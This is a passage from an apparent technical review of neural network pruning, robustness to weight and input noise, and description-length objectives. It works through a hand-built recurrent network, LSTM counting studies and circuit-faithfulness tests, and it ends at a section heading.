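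Noise-prune gives similar evidence, since each random draw keeps a different set of weights from the same trained network. The hand-built network also has four equally good sets of eight weights. The survival of a particular weight is therefore weak evidence that the task, or even the original network, required it.

### What a sharp collapse shows

Accuracy can collapse suddenly before pruning has reached the smallest possible program. The hand-built network stays perfectly accurate down to eight weights and then breaks. Each of those eight is necessary as long as the others stay fixed, but adjusting two weights makes a six-weight version exact.

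In larger networks, the collapse is even weaker evidence. Senthil and Chaudhuri changed the point at which it happens by using a different deletion rule, and Pan and colleagues did so by changing the training. The collapse also appears in digit recognition, where no short program is known. A network can collapse because it has too few connections left to carry the information it needs, or because it has lost every path to one of its outputs. Pesce and colleagues saw the variety of the network's predictions fall with its accuracy, which is consistent with lost paths, although damage to earlier layers could have the same effect.

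In a very small network, a researcher can test every possible mask. Ten weights allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, so the researcher could retrain each one from many starting points and see which can still do the task. This is impractical with 432 weights, but the researcher can instead prune repeatedly with different deletion rules and random starts. If the runs keep stopping at the same size, and their weights agree once the units have been matched and rescaled, that is much stronger evidence of a minimal program than one pruned network failing when more weights are removed.

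## Does a pruned solution tolerate small noise?

Noise changes many weights slightly, whereas deleting a weight sets that one weight to zero. Tolerance to noise matters because reading a program off a network usually involves rounding its weights. If we round a weight of 0.97 to 1, the program describes a slightly different network. That program describes the original well only if the rounding barely changes the network's behavior.

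For an algorithmic task, adding noise to the weights is usually a more useful test than adding it to the inputs, because input noise can change the correct answer. A handwritten 7 with a few grey specks is still a 7, but adding noise to two nearly equal numbers can change which is smaller, and then the network's answer should change too.

Random noise is much milder than noise chosen by an attacker. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.28. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, which raises it by 7.84. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses noise of the same size.

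### Fewer weights, but less redundancy

Pruning could make a network more tolerant of small noise, because there are fewer weights through which errors can enter, or less tolerant, because there are fewer spare connections to average the errors out.

Either a sparse or a redundant solution can tolerate noise better, depending on whether the noise scales with the weights. Suppose a signal reaches a unit through ten connections with weights of 0.1, or through a single connection with a weight of 1. If every weight has a random error of about 0.01, the ten errors partly cancel and add up to about √10 × 0.01, or 0.032. The single connection has an error of only 0.01, so the sparse version is more accurate. If each error is instead 1% of its weight, the ten errors are 0.001 each and add up to about 0.0032, while the single connection's error is still 0.01, so the redundant version is more accurate.

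Rounding to two decimal places produces errors of similar size for large and small weights, while rounding to two significant figures produces errors roughly proportional to the weight. Asking whether pruned networks are fragile therefore makes little sense without specifying how the noise depends on the size of the weights.

Rescaling also affects how much a small change to a weight matters. In ARC's hand-built network for finding the smaller of two numbers, reducing the weight from P to N by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, produces ties on 0.8% of inputs. In the equivalent version with P rescaled by 10, that weight is only 0.1, so the same reduction removes the connection and produces ties on 12.5% of inputs.

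### A small error in an exact program

The hand-built network also shows how quickly errors grow with noise. Like the deletion figures, the figures below were calculated from ARC's weights, not taken from a published source, and they depend on the same assumption about the inputs.

Suppose noise weakens P's connection to itself from −1 to −(1 − e), and the other nine weights stay exact. If x₀ is negative, P is zero after the first number and the change has no effect. If x₀ is positive, the network holds P = x₀ and N = 0, and after reading x₁ it has

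- P = ReLU(x₁ − (1 − e)x₀)
- N = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

When x₁ lies between (1 − e)x₀ and x₀, both units are positive and

P − N = 2x₁ − (2 − e)x₀

The network picks the first position when this is positive, which happens when x₁ is greater than (1 − e/2)x₀. But x₁ is still the smaller number, so the right answer is the second position. The errors fill a thin wedge of the (x₀, x₁) plane between the lines x₁ = (1 − e/2)x₀ and x₁ = x₀. The slopes of these lines differ by e/2. Near 45°, an angle changes by half as much as the slope, so the wedge is about e/4 radians wide. Dividing by the full circle gives

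error rate ≈ (e/4) ÷ 2π = e/(8π)

If the weight changes from −1 to −0.9, e is 0.1 and the network gets about 0.4% of pairs wrong. If it changes to −0.99, the network gets about 0.04% wrong.

Strengthening the connection to −1.1 instead produces ties on about 0.8% of inputs, because P and N are both zero when x₁ is slightly larger than x₀. Software that breaks ties in favor of the first option would get all of these inputs right.

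The four output weights tolerate much more noise. When the other weights are exact, only one of P and N is above zero at the end, so the answer depends on which one it is and not on the exact output weights. Changing any one output weight by 10% causes no errors. Across all ten weights, changing a single weight by 10% makes at most about 1.2% of answers wrong, counting ties as wrong.

This program is robust by most standards, but near-perfect accuracy takes much more precision than good accuracy does. ARC's trained network for the same task makes about one error in 13,000. According to the formula, weakening one self-connection in the hand-built network by 0.2% would cause the same error rate. ARC traced the trained network's low error rate to two coefficients that agree to within about one part in 2,000. This near-equality accounts for around 22 of the 40 bits in ARC's explanation. Small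 noise would disrupt it first, without changing the signs of the weights.

### Errors that build up with each step

The hand-built network reads only two numbers, so an error has little time to grow. A recurrent network that has to store a number for longer can be far more sensitive to noise.

Consider a single unit that stores a number by multiplying it by 1 at every step. If the weight is w instead of 1, the share of the number left after t steps is wᵗ:

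| Weight | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 1.01 | 110% | 270% |

In another illustrative calculation, keeping the stored number accurate to 1% over 100 steps requires a weight within about 0.0001 of 1. An exact program that tolerates noise on short inputs can therefore be fragile on long ones, and a noise test on short sequences may miss the problem. ARC's running-maximum units have the same weakness, but they only have to store their number for ten steps.

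A memory that stores one bit can avoid this. Suppose a unit replaces its value with tanh(2 × old value) at each step. Any positive value soon settles at 0.9575 and any negative one at −0.9575. If noise changes the 2 to 1.98, the resting values become 0.9555 and −0.9555, but the unit still keeps its bit indefinitely because each step pulls the value back toward the resting value. Regardless of the number of weights, a program made of discrete states like these can tolerate weight noise on inputs of any length, while a program that stores exact quantities in a unit like the one above can't.

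### Networks reduced to their signs

An extreme way to disturb the weights is to replace every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. This would leave ARC's hand-built network unchanged, since all its weights are already 1 or −1. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) tried it on trained image classifiers in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*.

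Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 units and about 50,000 weights, and each learned to tell two kinds of image apart. The researchers chose an easy and a hard task by comparing how similar the images looked. For handwritten digits, the easy pair was 0 and 7 and the hard pair was 7 and 9. They chose pairs of clothing pictures the same way. They trained 100 networks per task and didn't retrain them after any of the changes.

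With their full weights, networks for both tasks were highly accurate. Deleting the smallest weights reduced accuracy much faster on the hard task than on the easy one. Kumar, by contrast, found that performance on harder digit pairs sometimes rose slightly at moderate to high sparsity. The sign-only networks remained fairly accurate on the easy task, and pruning could improve them. On the hard task, their accuracy started close to chance, rose abruptly at a certain sparsity, and over some range exceeded that of equally pruned networks that had kept their full weights.

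A likely explanation is that taking signs makes a weight of 0.001 count as much as a weight of 1. An unpruned network has many tiny weights, which together outweigh the important ones. Pruning removes the tiny weights first, so the remaining signs mostly belong to weights that mattered. Deleting weights at random or starting with the largest produced no such improvement, which fits this explanation.

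The researchers also tested weight noise by adding a random number between −a and a to every weight. Networks trained on the easy task tolerated more noise than those trained on the hard one. Adding a moderate amount of noise before taking the signs of the weights improved the sign-only networks. Deliberately flipping the signs of the smallest weights gave a similar improvement. Noise can flip a small weight's sign without changing a large one's, so it may break up misleading patterns among the small weights. Noise can also help choose which weights to prune. In *Stochastic Pruning for Neural Networks*, Avendaño Muñoz, Cohen and Omidvar (2025) raised a large image classifier's accuracy at 90% sparsity from 29% to 81% by adding a well-chosen amount of noise before pruning in one pass.

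Jankowski and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of positive and negative weights matters more than their exact sizes. Shuffling the sizes among the positive weights, and separately among the negative ones, had little effect on the easy task. On the hard task, it lowered accuracy sharply until enough small weights had been pruned. This is encouraging for rounding a pruned network's weights to 1, −1 and 0, but a network can contain only these values and still be unreadable. With 90% of its weights deleted, one of these classifiers would still have about 5,000 nonzero weights, and the researchers didn't try to read a program from them.

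### Are pruned networks more sensitive to weight noise?

Jankowski and colleagues added noise only to unpruned networks, so their results can't answer this. Two other studies come closer.

Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, studied three-layer image classifiers that were trained to be sparse from the start, at 99% sparsity. Deleting the smallest 80% of the remaining connections reduced accuracy only slightly, but random noise, scaled to the average size of the weights in each layer, reduced it very quickly. A network that tolerates deletion may therefore not tolerate noise, because noise changes every weight, including the large ones that deletion leaves intact. The study had no dense networks for comparison, so it doesn't show that sparsity caused the sensitivity. It also compared two training methods,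 but its results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which one tolerated noise better.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, did compare pruned networks with unpruned ones. They were interested in faulty hardware, in which some weights get stuck at zero. They trained small digit classifiers to resist deliberately altered images, pruned and retrained them, and then set randomly chosen surviving weights to zero. They expected pruned networks to suffer more, because each surviving weight has more to do. The table gives the average accuracy on unaltered images over five runs, with the standard deviation:

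| Pruned beforehand | No faults | 40% of weights stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70% ± 31 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 81% ± 14 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 94% ± 1 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89% ± 7 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72% ± 17 |

Pruning did not appear to make the networks more fragile, and moderate pruning may have helped. But results varied so much between runs that the order of the rows could easily be due to chance. With 80% of the weights stuck at zero, every network was close to guessing. A weight stuck at zero is also a much cruder fault than one that is slightly off.

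All of these networks classify images. A brief search found no study that measured how weight noise affects a tiny algorithmic network before and after pruning. ARC recommends adding noise to the weights of its 432-weight network, but only to produce many slightly different networks on which researchers can test their methods for estimating accuracy. The missing experiment would take very little computing. The main difficulty would be making the comparison fair, which would require undoing any rescaling first and trying both noise of a fixed size and noise proportional to each weight.

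### A guarantee for worst-case input noise

For input noise, there is a theorem that seems to settle the matter in pruning's favour. It comes from Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, and concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The trained network is called a policy. An attacker may change each observation that the policy receives by up to ε, and the theorem limits how much reward the attack can cost:

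loss of reward ≤ α × c × L × ε

Here α depends on the size of the rewards and how much future rewards count, and c depends on how randomly the policy acts. L is an upper limit on how far the network's output can move for each unit of change in its input. For common activation functions such as ReLU, it is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the smaller of

- √(sum of the squared weights)
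- √(largest row total × largest column total), using absolute values

Setting a weight to zero can lower these sums but never raise them, so neither L nor the limit on the loss can rise. The proof assumes a feed-forward network that either picks from a list of actions or adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to its output. It also assumes the other weights stay the same, so it doesn't cover retraining.

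The theorem is correct about the limit L, but it doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's title, because the real sensitivity can rise while L falls. Suppose one positive input feeds two ReLU units with weights of 1, and their output weights are 1 and −0.9. The two paths nearly cancel, so the output changes by only 0.1 when the input changes by 1. If we delete the weight of −0.9, the output changes by 1, while L falls from 1.90 to 1.41. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper, local version of their limit can rise under pruning.

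The limit is also very loose. In the experiments, each step of delay reduced the weight of a future reward by 1%, and the randomness in the actions had a standard deviation of 0.1. For one simulated robot, ε was 0.075. With these values, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 5,900 × L, measured in units of the largest reward for a single step. But no attack could reduce the total reward by more than 200 such units, because the total always lies between −100 and 100. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless L is below about 0.034, which would mean the policy almost ignores what it observes. (This calculation uses the paper's formulas but doesn't appear in the paper.) A policy with all its weights deleted has the best possible guarantee, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

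The experiments are more informative about useful policies. Pedley and colleagues pruned during training and tested three simulated robots, using policies with two hidden layers of 256 units. At the best sparsity for each robot, magnitude pruning raised the average score under attack by about a quarter compared with the unpruned network. Since they chose that sparsity by looking at the scores, some of the gain may be luck. The details are also less tidy:

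| Robot | Trend described in the text | Best sparsity in the results table | Worst run (unpruned = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Improves up to about 40%, then declines | 30% | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | Performs well up to about 70% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | Collapses past 50% | 70% | 0.53 |

The best sparsity listed for Walker2d is higher than the level at which, according to the text, Walker2d collapses. The last column gives the lowest score under attack among several training runs, at the sparsity that worked best on average for each attack. Walker2d's worst run scored only about half as much as the unpruned baseline, although Pedley and colleagues write that the gains don't depend on lucky runs.

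### How noise reduces the amount that can safely go

Earlier evidence from image classifiers suggests the opposite. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how many weights a network can lose before its accuracy falls more than half a percentage point below the unpruned network's. They tested both networks on the same images, so damage that noise does to every network doesn't count against pruning.

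On clean photographs, ResNet20, the design that Maene and colleagues also used, could safely lose about 85% of its weights. With more random noise in the photographs, the safe amount dropped rapidly to zero, although a person could still recognise the pictures easily. The tests also covered other kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and changes in contrast. Averaged over all of these, the safe amount for ResNet20 was 67%. Two other networks, VGG16 and WRN16-8, could both lose 98% of their weights on clean photographs, but their averages on damaged ones were 81% and 96%, so networks that look equally prunable on clean data can differ a good deal on damaged data.

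These results are consistent with Pedley and colleagues' theorem, which limits how far the worst possible attack can move the output. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how often the network's answer was right under ordinary noise, which also depends on the gap between its scores for competing answers. If pruning halves both the network's sensitivity and the gap between its scores for "cat" and "dog", the network doesn't become more tolerant of noise.

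When Liebenwein and colleagues added noise to the images, a pruned network's answers matched those of its unpruned original more often than a separately trained network's did. The agreement weakened as they pruned further.

The researchers also recovered much of the lost tolerance by including damaged images in training and retraining. They could then safely prune about 85% of ResNet20's weights for both clean and damaged images, although the safe amount remained much lower for some kinds of damage. The smaller network was evidently capable of a more robust solution, but training on clean images had not produced it. The researchers kept the types of damage used for testing out of training, but both sets included noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and they suspect that the recovery would be weaker for an entirely new kind of damage.

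## Do trained networks stay close to exact programs?

ARC's trained network for finding the smaller of two numbers is almost exactly right, but its weights aren't the ones a person would choose.

### An exact answer without round numbers

ARC rescaled the trained network's two units so that the weights from the input became 1 and −1, as in the hand-built version. The other eight weights then had the same signs as the hand-built ones. The weight from each unit to itself was between −1 and 0, and both weights between the two units were at least 1.

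These signs and ranges settle most of the answers. The network's choice depends on the second output minus the first, which always has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change between six wedges of the (x₀, x₁) plane. In four of the wedges, the answer is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger, by any amount. The other two wedges contain the pairs in which x₀ and x₁ are almost equal, and there a₀ and a₁ have to match. As noted earlier, they agree to about 1 part in 2,000 (2¹¹ = 2,048). The mismatch shifts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these wedges. Together the shifts cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, which gives the error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

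The coefficients can match without any of the weights being round numbers. Suppose P's connection to itself is −s, its connection to N is c, and the output weights have size u for P and v for N. If x₀ is positive and x₁ is close to it, the network ends with P = x₁ − s·x₀ and N = c·x₀ − x₁. The second output is then

vN − uP = (vc + us)x₀ − (u + v)x₁

and the coefficients match when v(c − 1) = u(1 − s). A second equation, with the units' roles exchanged, covers negative x₀. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy both equations, including these:

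| | from the current number | from P | from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| into P | +1 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| into N | −1 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| into the first output | none | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| into the second output | none | −0.8 | +1.2 |

The inputs 5 and 4.9 leave P at 2.9 and N at 2.1. The outputs are −0.2 and 0.2, so the network correctly picks the second position, and it is right on every other pair of distinct numbers too. But if we round each weight to the nearest whole number, 8.3% of the answers become wrong. (This figure, too, comes from a direct calculation.)

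The network is exact because several of its weights together satisfy two equations. Rounding the weights one at a time can break those equations, so reading a small network this way may destroy the program the reader is looking for.

### A network that counts

Comparing two numbers takes only two steps, but counting is harder to get exactly right because the count can grow without limit. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab and aaabbb. Their networks read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. Nothing in the a's indicates when the first b will come, but once it does, the number of a's determines the rest of the string.

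They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its memory by the rule

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × change

The gates lie between 0 and 1, and the change lies between −1 and 1. Lan and colleagues built one such network by hand. They set some weights and biases to 127, which pushed both gates almost exactly to 1 and made the change +1 for an a and −1 for a b. One memory value therefore holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. For aabb it goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the return to 0 means the string is over. They call this network golden because it gives the correct probability for every next symbol, however long the string.

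They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties on the weights, the dropout and the stopping rule. They kept the network with the lowest error on held-out strings. It trained on strings up to n = 21 and handled every string up to n = 72. At n = 73 it started to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory values counted up and down, but the count leaked, much as a stored number shrinks when the weight that preserves it is slightly below 1.

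The held-out strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71. The network first failed on strings slightly longer than any Lan and colleagues had used to train or select it, so a test that stopped at n = 70 would have found no error.

Lan and colleagues think that more training or better luck wouldn't have helped, because the golden network doesn't score best on the usual training objectives. They build on a proof by El-Naggar and others that, in a simple recurrent network with ReLU units, the weights that give perfect counting do not minimise the standard error measures.

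### Measuring a network in bits

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, based on the minimum description length principle (MDL). The best network is the one that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data with the help of its predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 0.15 bits for 0.9. Good predictions therefore shorten the second part, and a complicated network lengthens the first.

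The bits in a weight are counted by writing it as a fraction and encoding the numerator and denominator separately. Each is encoded as a row of ones, one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. One more bit gives the sign. The weight 2/5 becomes 1 for the plus sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5, a total of 13 bits.

A small weight can take more bits to encode than a large one. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares 0.1 with 0.02234. Under this code, 0.1 is written as 1/10 and takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 is written as 1117/50,000 and takes 57. The weight 127 takes only 19 bits, and Lan and colleagues chose it over 128 to save bits.

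Applied to the networks for finding the smaller of two numbers, the code gives these lengths (again from a direct calculation, and leaving out the bits that say which connections exist):

| Exact network | Nonzero weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 10 | 70 |
| With the fractional weights above | 10 | 132 |
| Without self-connections, with weights of 2 between the units | 6 | 46 |

All three are always right, so the data can't separate them, but description length can.

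Penalizing description length also makes a network less likely to fit chance variation in its training data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3 and happens 315 times in 1,000 trials. A network that stores 0.315 describes these data in about 0.8 fewer bits than one that stores 0.3. But encoding the weight takes 31 bits for 63/200 and only 15 for 3/10, so the true value gives a shorter total description.

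Lan and colleagues compared this objective with the usual penalties on the weights' absolute values (L1) and on their squares (L2). They varied the weights of each network in two random directions and recorded the lowest score they found nearby:

| Objective | Near the golden network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Error + 0.1 × L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
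| Error + 0.1 × L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only description length ranks the golden network first. Much of the gap under L1 and L2 comes from the weights of 127, each of which adds about 1,600 to the L2 score. Gates reach almost exactly 1 with much smaller weights, so a golden network designed for these penalties would have scored far better. But the networks' errors are practically equal, so under any penalty on weight size, the network with smaller weights would still score better, whether or not it counts correctly.

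The golden network also had a shorter description than any of the nearby networks that Lan and colleagues examined. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because moving a network with round weights in a random direction turns its weights into long fractions, which take longer to describe. A network with round weights that computed the wrong thing would probably also have a shorter description than its neighbors.

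### Six languages and three kinds of training

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six artificial languages. The first consists of a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, and the second adds an equally long run of c's. These two require one or two counters. The third consists of matched parentheses and also requires a counter. The fourth mixes parentheses with square brackets, so the network has to remember which kind to close next. The fifth contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and the sixth is a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a golden recurrent network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones.

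In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm searched for both the connections and the weights. It repeatedly picked two networks, discarded the one with the worse score and replaced it with a randomly altered copy of the other. Each starting population contained the golden network among random ones. The table gives the length of the final network in bits and, in brackets, how far its prediction error on test strings was above the theoretical minimum:

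| Language | Golden | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Parentheses | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
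| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

On parentheses, the search with MDL ended with a network as short as the golden one and almost as accurate, while the search with L1 ended with one more than six times as long. The L1 network encoded the training strings in 56 fewer bits than the golden network did, but describing the network itself took 640 more bits. It had fitted chance patterns in the training data, and its test error rose by 7.5%.

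MDL didn't always preserve an exact solution. On the language with two kinds of bracket, the final network took 252 fewer bits to encode than the exact golden network, but the training data took about 9 more. If that 9-bit difference grew in proportion to the data, it would take about 29 times as many strings for the golden network to have the lower total. In toy English, the MDL network gave zero probability to some symbols that the grammar allows.

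The second experiment started every population with copies of the golden network and kept the connections fixed, so the search could change only weights and biases. The results with MDL stayed within 0.8% of the minimum on all six languages. The penalties did little harm on the two languages of equal runs, but on toy English the results were up to 12.7% above the minimum with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

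The third experiment used gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps. It started from the golden weights and covered only the three languages for which Abudy and colleagues had a golden network that gradient descent could adjust. They couldn't include MDL, because a fraction's length jumps up and down as the weight changes smoothly and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The test gaps were:

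| Language | At the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Parentheses | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every network drifted from its golden weights and became less accurate, but without a penalty, none drifted far. On parentheses, the sum of the absolute weights rose only from 20.75 to 21.14, while the description grew from 148 bits to 4,876, because almost any small change turns a round weight into a long fraction. This network was still close to an exact program in both distance and behaviour, but a person could no longer read the program from the digits of its weights.

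All three experiments started with an exact program already present, so they tested whether training keeps it, not whether training can find it. Searches that minimised description length (MDL) had produced at least three of the six golden networks, which gave MDL an advantage on those languages. The comparison is fairest for nested sums and toy English, where the researchers built the golden networks by hand. On those two languages, the MDL networks were less than half as long as the golden ones and had smaller test gaps than the networks from any other search.

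### Few weights can hold a lot of information

Sparsity counts weights, and a single weight can carry a long message in its digits. Lan and colleagues mention a scheme that packs a list of bits into one number below 1 by writing each 1 as the digit 3 and each 0 as the digit 1 in base 4. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

To read it back, we multiply by 4, take the whole part as the next digit, and repeat with the remainder. With enough digits, one weight could store the whole training set. The network would be extremely sparse and have a small L1 penalty, but it would have memorised the data.

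Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find weights like these. Computers also store each weight in a limited number of bits, often 32, which caps how much information it can hold. But ten 32-bit weights can still hold 320 bits, several times the 70 that describe the hand-built network.

At low precision, counting weights becomes a much better measure of simplicity. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out, if every weight takes the same number of bits, a network's description length is proportional to its number of weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a stronger link for networks that apply the same layers over and over and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest possible sum of absolute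 weights, measured in steps, approaches

K ÷ log₂ K

and the same holds for the sum of squares, measured in squared steps. Penalties like L1 and L2 can therefore favour short programs after all, provided that weights can't hide information in extra digits. But the theorem describes the best possible network for very complicated functions, and Musat notes that it leaves out whether training would reach that network.

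The logarithm in Musat's formula comes from information in the mask. There are about 2⁶⁶ ways to choose which ten of 432 weights to keep, so specifying the choice takes about 66 bits. It would take that many even if all ten remaining weights were 1 or −1. The fraction code needs only slightly more, 70 bits, for the weights' values, so a full account of a pruned network's complexity has to include the mask.

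None of these experiments tested iterative magnitude pruning. Unlike L1 regularization, it does not penalize the large weights that hold an LSTM's gates open, but its retraining also does not pull the surviving weights toward short fractions. A simple way to find out which effect matters more would be to prune the trained LSTM and check whether its count still leaked.

### Training for a short description

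Other researchers have tried to optimize sparsity or description length by gradient descent. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) replaces the number of nonzero weights, which changes in jumps, with a smooth substitute. Each weight has a gate that is open or shut at random during training, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains that this has an advantage over an L1 penalty because gradient descent with L1 tends to leave weights small instead of exactly zero. It also reports that the random gates can make training erratic and that the settings are hard to tune.

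*Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials deform, uses a version of this penalty to make the learned formulas easier to interpret. To keep training stable, it makes the gates random only in the first step. Both versions of the penalty count weights, not the bits needed to write them down, so a weight of 1117/50,000 adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 1.

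Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, made description length itself differentiable. They gave each weight a range of likely values instead of a single value, since a weight that needs little precision takes few bits to describe. They also made weights cheaper to describe when many of them cluster around a few shared values. They tested this on transformers that had to decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones:

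| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-set network had by far the best score, so the objective favoured the exact program. Gradient descent from random weights produced a network whose description was about 3,000 times as long. In a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues attributed a similar failure to the shared values merging into one broad cluster instead of separating into several narrow ones.

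This complicates Lan and colleagues' view that the objective is the problem. A better objective may be necessary, but it helped little here because training couldn't find the good solution. Blier and Ollivier (2018) had earlier reported a related problem in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. They found that training methods designed to minimise description length compressed data surprisingly poorly, and that a simple method of encoding the data in stages did much better.

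### Exact programs from step-by-step examples

Gradient descent can reach an exact program when the training data include more of the procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks that read one cell of a grid at a time, write a symbol there and move. The training data recorded every symbol that an expert program read and wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. For binary addition, a network trained on 25 such records, with numbers of at most three digits, passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest they tested.

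Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run other programs written on the grid. It trained on 75 records from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols, and then ran those programs and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state machines from their trained networks and proved that these machines carry out the target procedures on inputs of any length. In one version of the network, the weights define the probability of each move between states, and keeping only the most likely move from each state gives an exact machine for binary addition. Showing that the networks themselves are exact requires further assumptions about how stable the hidden states are. The researchers checked these assumptions by experiment but did not prove them.

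The grid probably helps as much as the detailed records do. Lan and colleagues' LSTM kept its count as a continuous value, which leaked, while Papazov and colleagues' networks store their digits externally as whole symbols. At each step the network writes the highest-scoring symbol, so a small error in the scores usually doesn't affect the next step.

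## Does a readable pruned network show what the original was computing?

A person can read a pruned network correctly and still be wrong about the network it came from. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the original network computes. The best-studied case is Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits are unusually readable. Another researcher has since checked whether the original models work the way the circuits suggest.

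### A search that rewards small circuits

Gao and colleagues made their models sparse during training by keeping only the largest weights, and fewer of them as training progressed through roughly the first half of each run. One of the researchers explains in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that sparse weights are appealing because they are a simple way to ensure that the parts of a model interact sparsely.

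They then tested the models on 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, because that determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next. To find the circuit for each task, they gave each node an adjustable number that switched it on or off, and trained these numbers to minimise

error on the task + c × number of nodes kept

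where c is the price of keeping a node. An on-off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they calculated the adjustments as if the switch were a smooth curve.

The target was an error of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. For each model and task, the researchers made 256 pruning runs with different settings, and the circuits improved a lot during the search. After each run, they also rescaled and shifted the model's final scores to suit the task, a step they aren't sure is principled. This search produced the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models.

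The search selects for small circuits that do the task, whether or not they work the way the whole model does, so their faithfulness needs separate tests.

### Replacing a unit with zero or with its average

To delete a unit from a running network, we have to replace its activity with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activity. Gao and colleagues used the average over the model's training text, which removes the information the unit carries but keeps its activity at its usual level.

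This choice can determine whether a unit looks important. In ARC's hand-built network for finding the smaller of two numbers, setting N to zero just before the network calculates its outputs makes those outputs P and −P. P is positive whenever the first position is correct, and otherwise the outputs tie. If ties go to the second position, the network makes no errors and N looks useless, but if they go to the first, the network is wrong half the time and N looks essential.

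With N at its average, there are almost no ties, but the network picks the first position only when the second number is larger by more than that average. It then gets about 15.5% of pairs wrong. (These figures come from a direct calculation, with both numbers drawn from the same bell curve.)

### Closing a quotation

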